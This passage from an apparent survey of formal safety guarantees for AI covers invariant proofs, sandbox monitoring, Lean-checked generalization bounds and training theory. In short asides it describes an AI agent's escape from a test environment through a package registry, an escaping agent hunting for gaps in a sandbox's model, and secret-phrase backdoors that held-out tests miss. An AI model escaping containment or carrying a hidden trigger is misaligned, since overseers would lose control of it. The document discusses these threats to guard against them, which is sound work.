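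No program can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, and critics sometimes raise this as an objection. Kang and Kim explain that this only rules out a single method that works for every program, so any particular program may still have a proof of safety. The usual proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out any violation. In the car example, the invariant is that the car was on the road at the last two steps. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that there is a proof of its safety before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof later. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI give the same answer to the objection.

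### How much of the world a model has to cover

In a critique also from 2024, Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules, so nobody could write a world model detailed enough to prove the safety of an AI system acting in the world.

Supporters reply that physicists know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has its own well-tested models. Sceptics accept most of this but doubt that it helps. Physicists can calculate the properties of one or two protons and neutrons directly from the theory of quarks, but not those of an oxygen nucleus, which has sixteen. Without experiments to guide the approximations, nobody could have worked out from the basic laws how water freezes under high pressure. In practice, engineers choose a different approximation for each problem, check it against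 data and add a safety margin for whatever it leaves out.

The sceptics seem right about how engineers get their models, but a safety proof needs only limits that the real system stays within, not exact laws, and measurement can supply those limits. The car proof uses no aerodynamics, only a limit on how much the wind can shift in one step. This approach works whenever the outside world affects the system in a few known ways and somebody can reliably quantify each one. Dickson's objection is much stronger where nobody knows what to measure. A proof that a new piece of DNA is harmless would need limits on everything it could do in a human body, and biologists cannot state them.

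Dickson also pointed out that a prediction needs initial data, and that nobody can measure the state of the world in enough detail. The car proof avoids this problem too, since it holds for any wind speed. The controller doesn't need to measure the wind because it keeps correcting for the wind's effects. An irreversible action, such as releasing an organism, can't be corrected this way, so its safety depends much more on what people know beforehand.

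It is also difficult to specify that an AI agent causes no harm. Suppose that an agent sends a series of ordinary requests to another company's database and triggers an unknown bug. A proof that the agent can never do this would need a model of that database, including the bug, and of every other system that the agent might contact. Proving that a system resists harm is far easier. For example, a proof that a server never reveals its cryptographic keys can cover every possible message from an attacker, because it concerns only the server's own behaviour.

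Some supporters have the narrower aim of making software, hardware and cryptography provably secure, so that even a hostile AI system could not break into them. This is more realistic, and achieving it would be valuable. But it would not stop an AI system that acted outside the protected infrastructure, for example by building its own or by persuading people to help it.

### Checking that the model still fits

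Dickson's remaining objection is that claims about physical things are hard to check. Anyone with a computer can check a formal proof, but somebody has to inspect a device to find out whether it matches its description, and the device may change afterwards. With Vehicle, for example, Agda rejects the proof if a single weight in the network file changes, because the fingerprint no longer matches. But if the car's sensor error grows from 0.25 to 0.4, the files stay the same and Agda still accepts the theorem, even though it no longer applies to the car.

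A system can watch for some of these changes while it runs. In the car example, the controller can calculate r, and the next sensor reading should differ from r by at most 2, with up to 1 from the wind and up to 1 from the errors in three readings. A larger difference proves that the wind or the sensor has gone beyond its limit. But the test misses many violations. For example, a wind shift of 1.5 can pass unnoticed if the sensor errors are small, even though the guarantee no longer holds. Supporters also propose tamper-proof hardware and networks of sensors that could detect changes from outside. These would help, but somebody would have to check them too.

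Kang and Kim describe the same gap for software. A safety proof relies on definitions of which parts of the real system count as inputs and which events count as violations. The proof takes these definitions as given, so no derivation can show that they fit the deployed system, and people have to compare the two. In the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment, the tests' model of the environment included the package registry, but only as a way to fetch packages. The real registry could also be made to send requests to other servers.

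A sandbox has the same problem. Its designers do not have to prove anything about the program inside, but they must know that every way out passes through the monitor. If they can list all the ways out, they can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the real system.

Such a mismatch is far more dangerous when there is an adversary than it is for the car. Years of wind records are good evidence for a limit on the wind's shifts, because gusts don't depend on what the model leaves out. An agent trying to escape searches for whatever the model omits, so thousands of uneventful runs are weak evidence that the model's limits will hold against it. A better test is to have skilled attackers, human or AI, try to make the real system do something that the model rules out.

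## Generalization bounds computed from measured error

A robustness certificate covers every input in a small region but does not show that the model's answers there are right. A generalization bound limits a model's average error rate, though any particular answer may still be wrong. The bound uses measurement more directly than the car proof did, because the measured error is a term in the proved inequality.

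### One fixed model

Suppose a classifier's inputs and their correct labels are drawn from a probability distribution D. The classifier's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new input drawn from D. Nobody can observe the true error, but people can observe the measured error, which is the fraction of n independent draws from D that the classifier mislabels.

If the developer settled on the model before drawing those n pairs, each pair is like a toss of the same biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of the tosses can stray:

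P(true error > measured error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is √(4.605/20,000), or about 0.015. If a model gets 3% of the examples wrong, its true error is therefore at most about 4.5%, with 99% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

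The 99% refers to the draw of the test set. If many testers each drew their own, at most about one in a hundred would get a set so easy that the bound failed. A tester cannot tell from the measured error alone whether this has happened.

### A model chosen on its training data

This bound does not apply to error on the training data, because training selected the model for doing well on those examples. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, but that person's next guess is no more likely to be right than anyone else's.

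The remedy is to make the inequality hold for every model the procedure could have returned. Call this set H. Each model in H has a chance of at most e^(−2nε²) of looking better than it is by more than ε, so the chance that any of them does is at most |H| times as large. Solving for ε again gives

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so H is finite. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible settings, and ln|H| is about 11,090. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.30. With a million weights, the margin is 9.6. The bound still holds, but it is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.30 would take 60 million examples.

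### Two digit classifiers in Coq

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) proved both bounds in Coq and applied them to networks trained in TensorFlow. They modeled the training program as an unknown function that takes a training set and returns weights. The proofs hold for any such function, so Bagnall and Stewart did not have to verify TensorFlow or prove that training converges.

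The two networks recognize handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST. Each has 7,940 weights and one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units. One has 16-bit weights. In the other, Bagnall and Stewart restricted every weight to 2 bits, or four possible values, with a shared shift and scale for each layer. This cut the network's description from 127,104 bits to 15,944. They used 240,000 training examples, 40,000 held-out examples and a δ of one in a billion.

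| Weights | Training accuracy | Guarantee from training data | Test accuracy | Guarantee from held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

The coarser weights lowered accuracy by about three points but raised the guarantee computed from training data by 24 points, so anyone who used that guarantee to choose between the networks would pick the less accurate one. The guarantee computed from held-out data ranks them correctly. Its margin is 0.016 for both networks because it does not depend on the number of weights.

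Bagnall and Stewart defend the training-data bound because it needs no test set, which helps when data are scarce. But the bound is also looser with less data. Even with 240,000 examples, it guaranteed only 53% accuracy for a network that was right about 96% of the time.

Coq checked the inequality for each network's own set of possible weights. The development takes two textbook inequalities and some facts about floating-point types as axioms. Coq did not check the accuracy figures, which came from a small unverified program that fed images to the network and a Python script that averaged the results. A counting mistake would carry over into the guarantee, though counting correct answers is much easier to get right than exporting a network to a verifier.

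### Lean libraries for learning theory

One reason the training-data bound is so loose is that ln|H| counts two networks as different even if they differ only in the last bit of one weight. Later theory measures how differently the models in H can behave. Rademacher complexity does this by replacing the labels with coin tosses σᵢ, each +1 or −1, and asking how well the best model in H can match them:

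R = E[max over f in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)].

If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class of models flexible enough to fit pure noise has R close to 1. When R is computed for the models' losses, scaled between 0 and 1, the margin becomes 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) proves a generalization bound in Lean and applies it to linear predictors, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If no input vector is longer than B and no weight vector is longer than W, the Rademacher complexity R is at most BW/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With B = 1, W = 10 and 60,000 examples, that limit is about 0.04, whether the predictor has a thousand weights or a million, because it depends on the length of the weight vector and not on the number of weights. This result covers only models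 with no hidden layers.

Dudley's integral bounds such complexities. Let N(ε) be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class, so that models closer together than ε count roughly as one. The integral adds up √(ln N(ε)) over all scales ε. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalized it in *AI4SLT*, as part of about 30,000 lines of Lean on empirical processes. The theory of empirical processes studies how far sample averages differ from true averages across a whole class of functions at once.

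They applied the theory to two kinds of linear regression, one of which allows more weights than examples. For ordinary linear regression, they proved that the average squared prediction error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r), where σ is the noise level, r is the number of independent directions in the input data, and n is the number of examples. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and the true relationship is linear. The result shows how the error shrinks with more data, but the formal statement establishes only that suitable positive constants C₁ and C₂ exist, not their values, so nobody can compute a number from it.

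Formalization revealed problems that people might otherwise have missed. Zhang and colleagues reported three false statements in their own library that had survived several rounds of review by an AI model and that people found only by constructing counterexamples. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, examined a gap in the standard proof for infinite classes. The proof uses the probability that some model in the class looks misleadingly good, but for an uncountable class it is not obvious that this event has a probability. Gupta showed in Lean that a weaker condition than the one a recent analysis imposed is enough. This matters for the theory but not for a stored network, whose weights can take only finitely many values.

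The library StatsMLlib now combines the work of Sonoda and colleagues with that of Zhang and colleagues. Its list of generalization bounds includes ones for linear and kernel predictors, threshold classifiers and finite classes, but none for neural networks. Networks with 16-bit weights form a finite class, so the finite-class theorem applies to them, but for a million weights and 60,000 examples the margin would again be far above 1.

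Another library, Robert Sneiderman's FormalSLT, comes closer to real data. In its worked example, two predictors make forecasts on the same stream of observations. At each reporting time the user selects the one with the lower loss so far, and the theorem allows for this selection. On recorded occupancy data, the theorem gave an upper bound of 0.073 on the Brier risk over 8,224 observations. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The bound is informative, but it applies to the average risk over the observations already made, not the risk in future use.

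None of these Lean results gives an informative number for a modern network from its training data. Bounds proved on paper have come closer. PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln|H| with a distance between two probability distributions over models, one chosen before seeing the data and one after. If the first gives every model in H equal probability and the second puts all its probability on one model, the distance is ln|H|, but a better choice of the first distribution can make it much smaller. FormalSLT includes PAC-Bayes theorems. But according to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out test.

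*Bound to Disagree* (2026) takes a detour through a simpler model that has a good bound of its own. The large model can be wrong only where the simple one is wrong or where the two disagree, so

error of large model ≤ error of simple model + rate of disagreement.

The second term is easy to estimate because measuring disagreement requires no labels. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) instead uses verification methods to bound how much a trained model could change if its training data changed slightly. The method can be applied to classification heads (small output layers) trained on top of large language models, though the bound covers only the training of the head, not that of the language model.

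### When the sampling premise fails

Every step so far has assumed that the test examples are independent draws from D and that later inputs come from the same D. In Lean, Sonoda and colleagues build independence into the probability measure on samples, so it does not appear as a separate condition. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) has a named hypothesis of exchangeability, the weaker condition that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Lean cannot check whether the data were collected in a way that satisfies either assumption.

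A violation can greatly widen the margin. Suppose the 10,000 test questions come from 100 unrelated documents, and the questions about each document are so alike that the model gets them all right or all wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent results, and the margin is 0.15 instead of 0.015.

Developers also commonly violate the bound's assumptions by using the test set during development, but the bound can be adjusted to account for some of this use. If a developer fixes 100 models in advance and reports the one that does best on the test set, H has 100 members and the margin rises only to 0.021. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) applies this type of bound to a fixed set of candidates and a sealed audit set, and has an accompanying Lean development.

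The margin is much wider if the developer looks at each score before building the next model. A test of 10,000 questions has 10,001 possible scores, so the hundredth model could be any of up to 10,001⁹⁹, depending on the 99 scores before it. The margin is then about 0.21. This assumes that the developer learned only the scores from the test set. There is no comparable correction if the questions leaked into the training data.

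Inputs also change after deployment. If 10% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, the model with a true error of at most 4.5% could have an overall error as high as 0.9 × 4.5% + 10%, or about 14%. This calculation is useful when somebody can measure the share of unfamiliar requests, but new users may send requests that look familiar and have different correct answers.

An adversary is harder to account for, because someone who finds inputs that a model gets wrong can send only those. The model will then fail every time, even though its true error over D stays low. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase has the same effect. If the phrase never occurs in D, the held-out bound remains correct, but the test does not reveal the backdoor. Bagnall and Stewart list poisoned training data, interference with sampling and drift in the inputs as threats that their proofs do not rule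 out.

### Testing large models

The held-out bound applies equally to a digit classifier and a model with a trillion weights. The tester doesn't need the weights or a Lean description of the network. If the tested program is the one users get, the measurement already includes floating-point rounding errors, so the proof doesn't have to account for them separately. The proof is the least doubtful part of the argument. Hoeffding published his inequality in 1963, and a formal proof of it adds little confidence, although machine checking is more valuable for complicated bounds.

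For a language model, researchers must also decide what counts as an error. If another model grades the answers, the bound is an upper limit on how often that grader would mark an answer wrong. A grader that misses misleading answers will therefore lower both the measured error and the bound.

Safety often depends on failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) points to a test-set bound published by Langford in 2005, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality for such failures because it uses the exact probabilities of coin tosses. A model that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 1% once p is above about 4.6/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate is therefore below 0.046% at 99% confidence, compared with 1.5% from Hoeffding's inequality. But a service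 that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 460,000 times a day at that rate. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than one request in a million fails would take about 4.6 million independent tests without a failure.

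## Machine-checked theories of training

Bagnall and Stewart's bounds hold for any training program, even one that returns useless weights. A theory of training has to explain why the program finds good weights. A network's loss is a complicated function of its weights, so a procedure that always reduces the loss could end at a local minimum far above the lowest possible value.

Researchers have checked parts of two theories of training in Lean. One, the theory of the neural tangent kernel, covers networks so wide that training only has to change each weight slightly. The other replaces the neural network with a tree tensor network, a simpler model whose loss surface is easier to analyse.

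### Why a very wide network is almost linear in its weights

Zhu studies a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/√p) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Here p is the width (the number of neurons). Neuron j has input weights wⱼ, an output weight aⱼ and a bias bⱼ, and σ is a smooth bounded function such as tanh. Training changes the weights but leaves the biases fixed.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1. Because of the factor 1/√p, the output's slope with respect to any one weight is about 1/√p. If each neuron's weights move by about 1/√p in the right direction, each neuron adds about 1/p to the output, and all p neurons together add about 1. Because σ is curved, a straight-line approximation is off by about (1/√p) × (1/√p)² per neuron, or 1/√p in total. With 10,000 neurons, the movement per neuron and the total error are both about 0.01, and with a million neurons, both are about 0.001.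 So over the range that training covers, the output of a very wide network is almost linear in the weights, although it is still curved in the input x. For a linear model with squared error, the loss surface is a simple bowl.

The bound on the curvature error depends on how one measures the neurons' movement, and written proofs often don't state the measure. If a proof limits only the largest movement of any one neuron, all the neurons may move by 1 at once, and the error can grow like √p. If it limits the sum of the squared movements, the error shrinks like 1/√p. Zhu had to choose between these measures to write the argument in Lean, and proved the 1/√p bound assuming that the training error decays. The repository still contains an older theorem that uses the first measure. By Zhu's calculation, its premise fails for wide networks unless a number that is supposed to be constant grows with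 the width. Lean's kernel accepts that theorem too, because a proof can be valid even when nothing satisfies its premises.

### The equation for the training error

Let rᵢ be the network's output on training example i minus the correct label, so that the loss is ½ Σᵢ rᵢ². Zhu's theorem is about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If θ is the list of all trained weights, then

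dθ/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

The error on example k changes at the rate ∇f(xₖ)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

drₖ/dt = −Σᵢ Kₖᵢ rᵢ, where Kₖᵢ = ∇f(xₖ)·∇f(xᵢ).

The table K is the neural tangent kernel. It has a row and a column for each training example, and each entry measures how much a training step that corrects the model's output on one example also changes its output on another.

Suppose there are two training examples, and K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Adding the two equations shows that r₁ + r₂ decays like e^(−1.5t), and subtracting them shows that r₁ − r₂ decays like e^(−0.5t). The rates 1.5 and 0.5 are the eigenvalues of K, and the smaller one determines how long training takes. If the two inputs were identical, all four entries would be equal, the smaller eigenvalue would be 0, and r₁ − r₂ would never change, because no network can give the same input two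 different labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when all the eigenvalues are positive, some movement of the weights can correct any pattern of errors on the training set.

More generally, if the smallest eigenvalue of K never falls below λ, then

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 rᵀKr ≤ −2λ‖r‖²,

and so ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖r(0)‖² e^(−2λt). The squared error shrinks exponentially. The hard part is showing that λ stays positive, because K depends on the weights and therefore changes during training.

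### The theorem and its premise

Zhu starts with p/2 random neurons and makes a copy of each. One member of each pair has output weight +1 and the other −1, so they cancel and the network initially outputs 0 for every input. The initial errors are then just the labels y with their signs reversed. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel's average over all possible random neurons. If λ₀ is positive and the width exceeds certain explicit limits, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, gradient flow exists, follows a unique path and satisfies

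‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2)

at all times. The exponent is smaller than the 2λ₀t of a perfectly fixed kernel because the proof makes two allowances. The random choice of neurons may reduce the smallest eigenvalue from λ₀ to λ₀/2, and training may reduce it further to λ₀/4. Doubling λ₀/4 gives the rate λ₀/2.

Justifying the allowance for training risks circular reasoning, because the kernel stays almost fixed if the weights barely move, the weights barely move if the error vanishes quickly, and the error vanishes quickly if the kernel stays almost fixed. The proof avoids this by considering the first moment at which the kernel could have changed too much. Until then the error decays at the stated rate, which limits each neuron's total movement to a constant divided by √p. For large enough p, movement this small cannot change the kernel that much, so the kernel stays almost fixed throughout training.

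In the version that Zhu submitted for review, the limit on each neuron's movement was a premise. The current version proves it.

The remaining premise about the data, that λ₀ is positive, also depends on the starting weights. If every neuron started with zero weights and zero bias, the average kernel for tanh would be the table of dot products between inputs. That table has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are more examples than numbers in each input, as in Zhu's test case of 16 examples with 8 numbers each. For Gaussian starting weights and zero biases, there are proofs on paper that λ₀ is positive for tanh as long as no two inputs are parallel. Checking that condition doesn't require estimating an eigenvalue, but Zhu has not formalized those proofs.

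Knowing that λ₀ is positive is not enough to apply the theorem, however, because the required width depends on the value of λ₀. One of the width conditions grows like 1/λ₀⁴, so if an estimate of λ₀ is twice the true value, the width computed from that condition will be 16 times too small.

### How wide the network has to be

Zhu calculated the two width conditions for tanh, random inputs of length 1 and a failure probability of 1%, using numerical estimates of λ₀.

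| Condition | Neurons for 16 examples | Neurons for 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random start gives a kernel close to the average | 180–270 million | 390–900 million |
| Kernel stays close to its starting value | 2.5–5.4 quadrillion | 10–55 quadrillion |

By comparison, the MNIST network in TorchLean's experiments has 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and layers in large language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands. A network of 2.5 quadrillion neurons that learned 16 examples, with 8 input weights and one output weight per neuron, would take up 90 petabytes in 32-bit numbers.

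Formalizing the proof revealed a lot of slack in the first condition. The starting kernel is an average of independent random contributions, one from each pair of neurons. The matrix Bernstein inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value, given the largest possible contribution and a bound on the variance. The standard argument bounds the variance as though every contribution were always as large as possible. Zhu's Lean version takes the variance bound as a separate input, which made it easy to see how loose the standard bound is. A sharper bound was already known in the mathematical literature.

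To measure the slack, Zhu drew ten sets of random inputs and estimated the variance for each from 400,000 random samples of the weights. For 16 examples, the standard bound is 1,024 and the median estimate was about 20. To keep the starting kernel within 0.3 of its average with 99% probability, the standard bound requires 400,108 neurons and the median estimate requires about 8,900, or 45 times fewer. The reduction ranged from 36-fold to 53-fold for 16 examples and from 94-fold to 121-fold for 32.

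Lean proves the inequality, but the savings come from simulations. If a simulation underestimates the variance, the resulting width will be too small. Zhu's original submission also reported savings for clipped ReLU, an activation function the theorem does not cover. The tanh figures replace the clipped ReLU figures.

The sharper bound does not currently change the final width, because Zhu has not yet built it into the main theorem. Even without the first condition, the second would still require quadrillions of neurons.

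### What an almost fixed kernel leaves out

Real networks may begin to train almost linearly at much smaller widths than the proof requires. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) measured the kernel in networks trained on standard sets of small images. The kernel did not stay fixed, since its overall size grew throughout training. But beyond a certain width, the networks lost the ability to learn features. In these experiments, that width was less than a tenth of the typical width of a large language model, and roughly a trillion times smaller than the width in Zhu's theorem.

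A network learns features when training changes how it represents data internally. For example, some neurons may come to respond to edges in an image. If the weights barely move, this representation can't change much. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes such a network as effectively a fixed feature extractor. Practical networks learn features, and many researchers think this is a large part of why they work so well.

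Very wide networks can still learn features. According to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026), researchers developed the maximal update parametrization, a different way of scaling weights and learning rates, to preserve feature learning as networks get wider. Nikolaou and colleagues found their threshold in image classifiers with standard starting weights, so it may not apply to language models. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also qualifies the claim that the kernel regime involves no feature learning, noting that one well-known comparison used a linear network with one hidden layer.

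Zhu's theorem explains how training can reach zero error on the training examples, but not how a network learns a rule that works on new inputs. The theorem holds for any labels, so a sufficiently wide network would fit random labels as well as correct ones.

### Tree tensor networks

Some rules are very hard for gradient descent to learn. A standard example is the parity of a set of bits, meaning whether the number of 1s in it is odd. Neural networks can compute parity, but a theorem by Michael Kearns implies that gradient descent cannot efficiently learn the parity of an unknown set of bits when it uses only limited-precision averages over the data. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) looked for a model with the same difficulty that is simple enough to analyse.

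The model, a tree tensor network, is a tree of small units. Each unit takes a list of numbers from every branch below it and passes a new list upward. Its output must be linear in each incoming list when the others stay fixed. For example, the product xy is linear in x when y is fixed and in y when x is fixed, but not in both together. If every unit has only one input, the tree is a chain of matrices, known as a deep linear network. Theorists have studied deep linear networks for decades, but these networks can compute only linear functions. Units that combine two or more inputs allow the model to compute nonlinear functions too, such as products.

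To compute parity, write the bit 0 as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). Let each unit take (u₀, u₁) and (v₀, v₁) and return

(u₀v₀ + u₁v₁, u₀v₁ + u₁v₀).

For the bits 1 and 0, the unit returns (0, 1), which stands for 1. For the bits 1 and 1, it returns (1, 0), which stands for 0. These outputs are the parity of the two bits. The unit's trainable weights are the eight coefficients that determine how much each of the four products contributes to each output. For parity, four of them are 1 and four are 0. Two such units can process four bits in pairs, and a third can combine their results. A tree built this way needs n − 1 units for n bits. Similar units can represent any logical formula that uses each variable only once.

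### Local minima and saddle points

Furman and colleagues define the loss as the average squared error over all possible inputs. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. At a local minimum, no small change lowers the loss, so gradient descent can get stuck there permanently. At a saddle point, some small change lowers the loss, but gradient descent may take a long time to find it.

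A chain of two units with one weight each, a and b, shows both ideas. The output is ab and the target is 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is zero wherever ab = 1, with loss 0, and also at a = b = 0, with loss ½. Moving both weights from 0 to a small number t lowers the loss from ½ to ½(1 − t²)², so a = b = 0 is a saddle point.

The two theorems that Furman and colleagues checked in Lean extend this picture to every tree tensor network. Both require the target to be realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly.

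The first theorem is that every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum, with zero loss. "Minimum norm" means that no other weights with the same output have a smaller sum of squares. In the example, a = 4 and b = 1 give the same output as a = b = 2, but only a = b = 2 has minimum norm, because 2² + 2² = 8 is less than 4² + 1² = 17. Furman and colleagues also proved on paper that gradient flow preserves minimum norm if training starts with it, and that a penalty on the squared weights pushes training toward it.

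The second theorem is that every critical point other than a global minimum is rank-deficient. This means at least one unit uses fewer independent directions on one of its connections than the connection could carry. For example, at a = b = 0, the connection between the two units could carry one number but carries nothing.

The proof of the first theorem shows how training could escape from such a point. At a critical point with minimum norm and positive loss, some connected group of N units has unused directions. Changing only some of these units along those directions has no effect on the output, because a neighbouring unit does not respond to the change. But if all N change together by t, the output changes in proportion to tᴺ, and the right choice of directions lowers the loss, so the point cannot be a local minimum. If N is large, though, the improvement is tiny at first.

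### The parity saddle

Parity provides an example of such a flat saddle. Suppose every weight in the tree is ½. Whatever the input, the network then gives ½ for "even" and ½ for "odd". Furman and colleagues proved that moving a small distance d away from this point can lower the loss by at most a constant times

d^(n/2 + 1).

In their terminology, the saddle has order at least n/2. The network can improve only if its answer starts to depend on every bit at once. The output of each of the n/2 units at the bottom of the tree does not depend on its two bits until its own weights change, and the unit at the top gives the same value to both answers until its weights change too. So at least n/2 + 1 units must change together.

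The power of d makes a large difference to how quickly training can leave the saddle. If the loss falls like dᵏ, its slope is proportional to dᵏ⁻¹. Leaving out the constants, gradient flow needs the following times to get from d = 0.01 to d = 1:

| Saddle | Power k | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saddle | 2 | 4.6 |
| Parity of 4 bits | 3 | 99 |
| Parity of 8 bits, smallest power the proof allows | 5 | 333,333 |
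| Parity of 8 bits, conjectured power | 7 | 2 billion |

Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true order is n − 2, which would make the power n − 1, the number of units in the tree. They checked this numerically for n = 4 and n = 8. The check at n = 4 adds little evidence, because the proved limit and the general escape route, in which all three units change at once, both give a power of 3. The only informative case is n = 8, where the proved limit is 5 and the conjecture gives 7. One such case is weak evidence for a formula about every n, but the paper's main claims do not depend on the conjecture.

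Furman and colleagues suggest that saddles like this one may be why gradient descent fails on parity, but they do not prove that training usually comes near this one. Their calculation also concerns the parity of all n bits, whereas Kearns's theorem is about the parity of an unknown subset of them.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Only the two theorems about local minima and rank are in Lean. Furman and colleagues left out a corollary, which does not require minimum norm, that from any point with positive loss there is a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. Its proof uses real algebraic geometry and geometric invariant theory, which they considered outside the scope of the project. They also left out the parity saddle and the result that gradient flow preserves minimum norm. The claims about how training behaves therefore rest on ordinary written proofs.

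Formalization exposed a gap in the written proof of the first theorem. One step shrinks every connection to the smallest size that can still represent the target. If the target is zero for every input, that size is 0, but the definition of a tree tensor network requires positive sizes. Furman and colleagues added a short separate argument for this case, and the theorem did not change.

AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the Lean code. Furman and colleagues ran Comparator on it and checked by hand that the two formal statements and their definitions matched the paper. They did not audit the proofs line by line, which is unnecessary because the kernel checks them.

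Furman and colleagues argue that theorists should routinely machine-check their proofs about simplified models of learning. Such results are often self-contained, and later papers can reuse their definitions, which makes assumptions easier to compare. AI models can now do most of the work of formalizing them. The researchers acknowledge that a proof cannot show whether a simplified model captures what happens in practice.

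This is a good argument for theorems like their two, which mostly need linear algebra. But they chose those theorems partly because Mathlib already had the background they needed. If other theorists do the same, they may check the parts of a theory that are easiest to check rather than the parts most likely to be wrong.

### Hopfield networks and reinforcement learning

Other Lean proofs cover older learning algorithms. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) formalizes the Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982. Each neuron is either +1 or −1, and neurons update one at a time according to a weighted sum of the others. An update never raises a quantity called the energy. If a neuron changes and the energy stays the same, the number of +1s goes up, so the network can never return to a state it has left. With n neurons there are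 only 2ⁿ states, so the network must eventually stop changing. If the neurons update in a fixed, repeating order, this takes at most n·2ⁿ updates, or 10,240 for ten neurons.

The formalization showed that textbooks often omit the requirement that the network keep updating every neuron. Without this requirement, the network may never update a neuron that still needs to change.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a machine-checked convergence proof for Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The proof shows that the algorithm's estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1, assuming finitely many states and actions, a fixed rule for choosing actions while learning, and suitably shrinking step sizes. *CertRL* (2020) had already formalized convergence proofs in Coq for value iteration and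 policy iteration, which calculate from a known model of the environment. Learning from random experience is harder to analyse, and Zhang cites errors in published proofs, including an entirely wrong major result in a peer-reviewed paper.

These theorems don't assume unrealistically wide networks, and they describe algorithms that people can run. But Zhang's version of Q-learning stores a separate number for every pair of state and action, which is impossible for a language model because it can encounter too many different texts.

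### Testing the two theories

| | Neural tangent kernel | Tree tensor networks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two-layer tanh network | Substitute for a neural network |
| Loss | Error on a fixed training set | Average error over all possible inputs |
| Main checked result | Training error falls at a stated rate | Minimum-norm local minima are global |
| Main obstacle to practical use | Enormous width | Different architecture |

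Neither theory covers the usual way of training, in which each step uses a small random sample of the data. Zhu's gradient flow uses the whole training set at every moment. Furman and colleagues treat sampled training as gradient descent on the average loss with added noise. For simplicity, they assume the noise is equally strong in every direction, an assumption they call unrealistic. The noise might push training away from a saddle sooner, but it might rarely produce the coordinated change needed to leave a very flat one.

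To test the kernel theory, researchers could train tanh networks on the same 16 examples at widths from a hundred to a million, with very small steps, and track the kernel and the error. The argument behind the theorem suggests that the kernel's change during training should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√p. These widths are all far below what the theorem requires, so no result could contradict it. But if the error stayed under the predicted curve at a width of 10,000, for example, the theorem would require far more width than these examples need. To check whether the theory is relevant to a network in use, researchers could measure how much that network's kernel changes during training. If it changes a lot, as it did in the narrower networks of Nikolaou and colleagues, an almost fixed kernel does not explain how the network learns.

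Tree tensor networks need a different experiment because their theorem does not transfer to ordinary networks. Furman and colleagues give counterexamples, some from earlier work, in which bad critical points or local minima appear without the assumption of minimum norm, a realizable target, squared loss or a tree structure. Language models usually train on a different loss, and they reuse internal values in many places, so their connections do not form a tree.

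The theory could still be right about the mechanism. To test this, researchers could train ordinary ReLU networks on random samples of parity and of easier functions, and calculate the effective rank of each layer's weights whenever the loss plateaus. If the plateaus coincided with low rank, and lasted longer when more parts of the network had to change together, tree tensor networks would look like a useful guide to how ordinary networks train. If ordinary networks often stalled with every layer at full rank, those stalls would have some other cause.

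## Accuracy guarantees derived from explanations of small transformers

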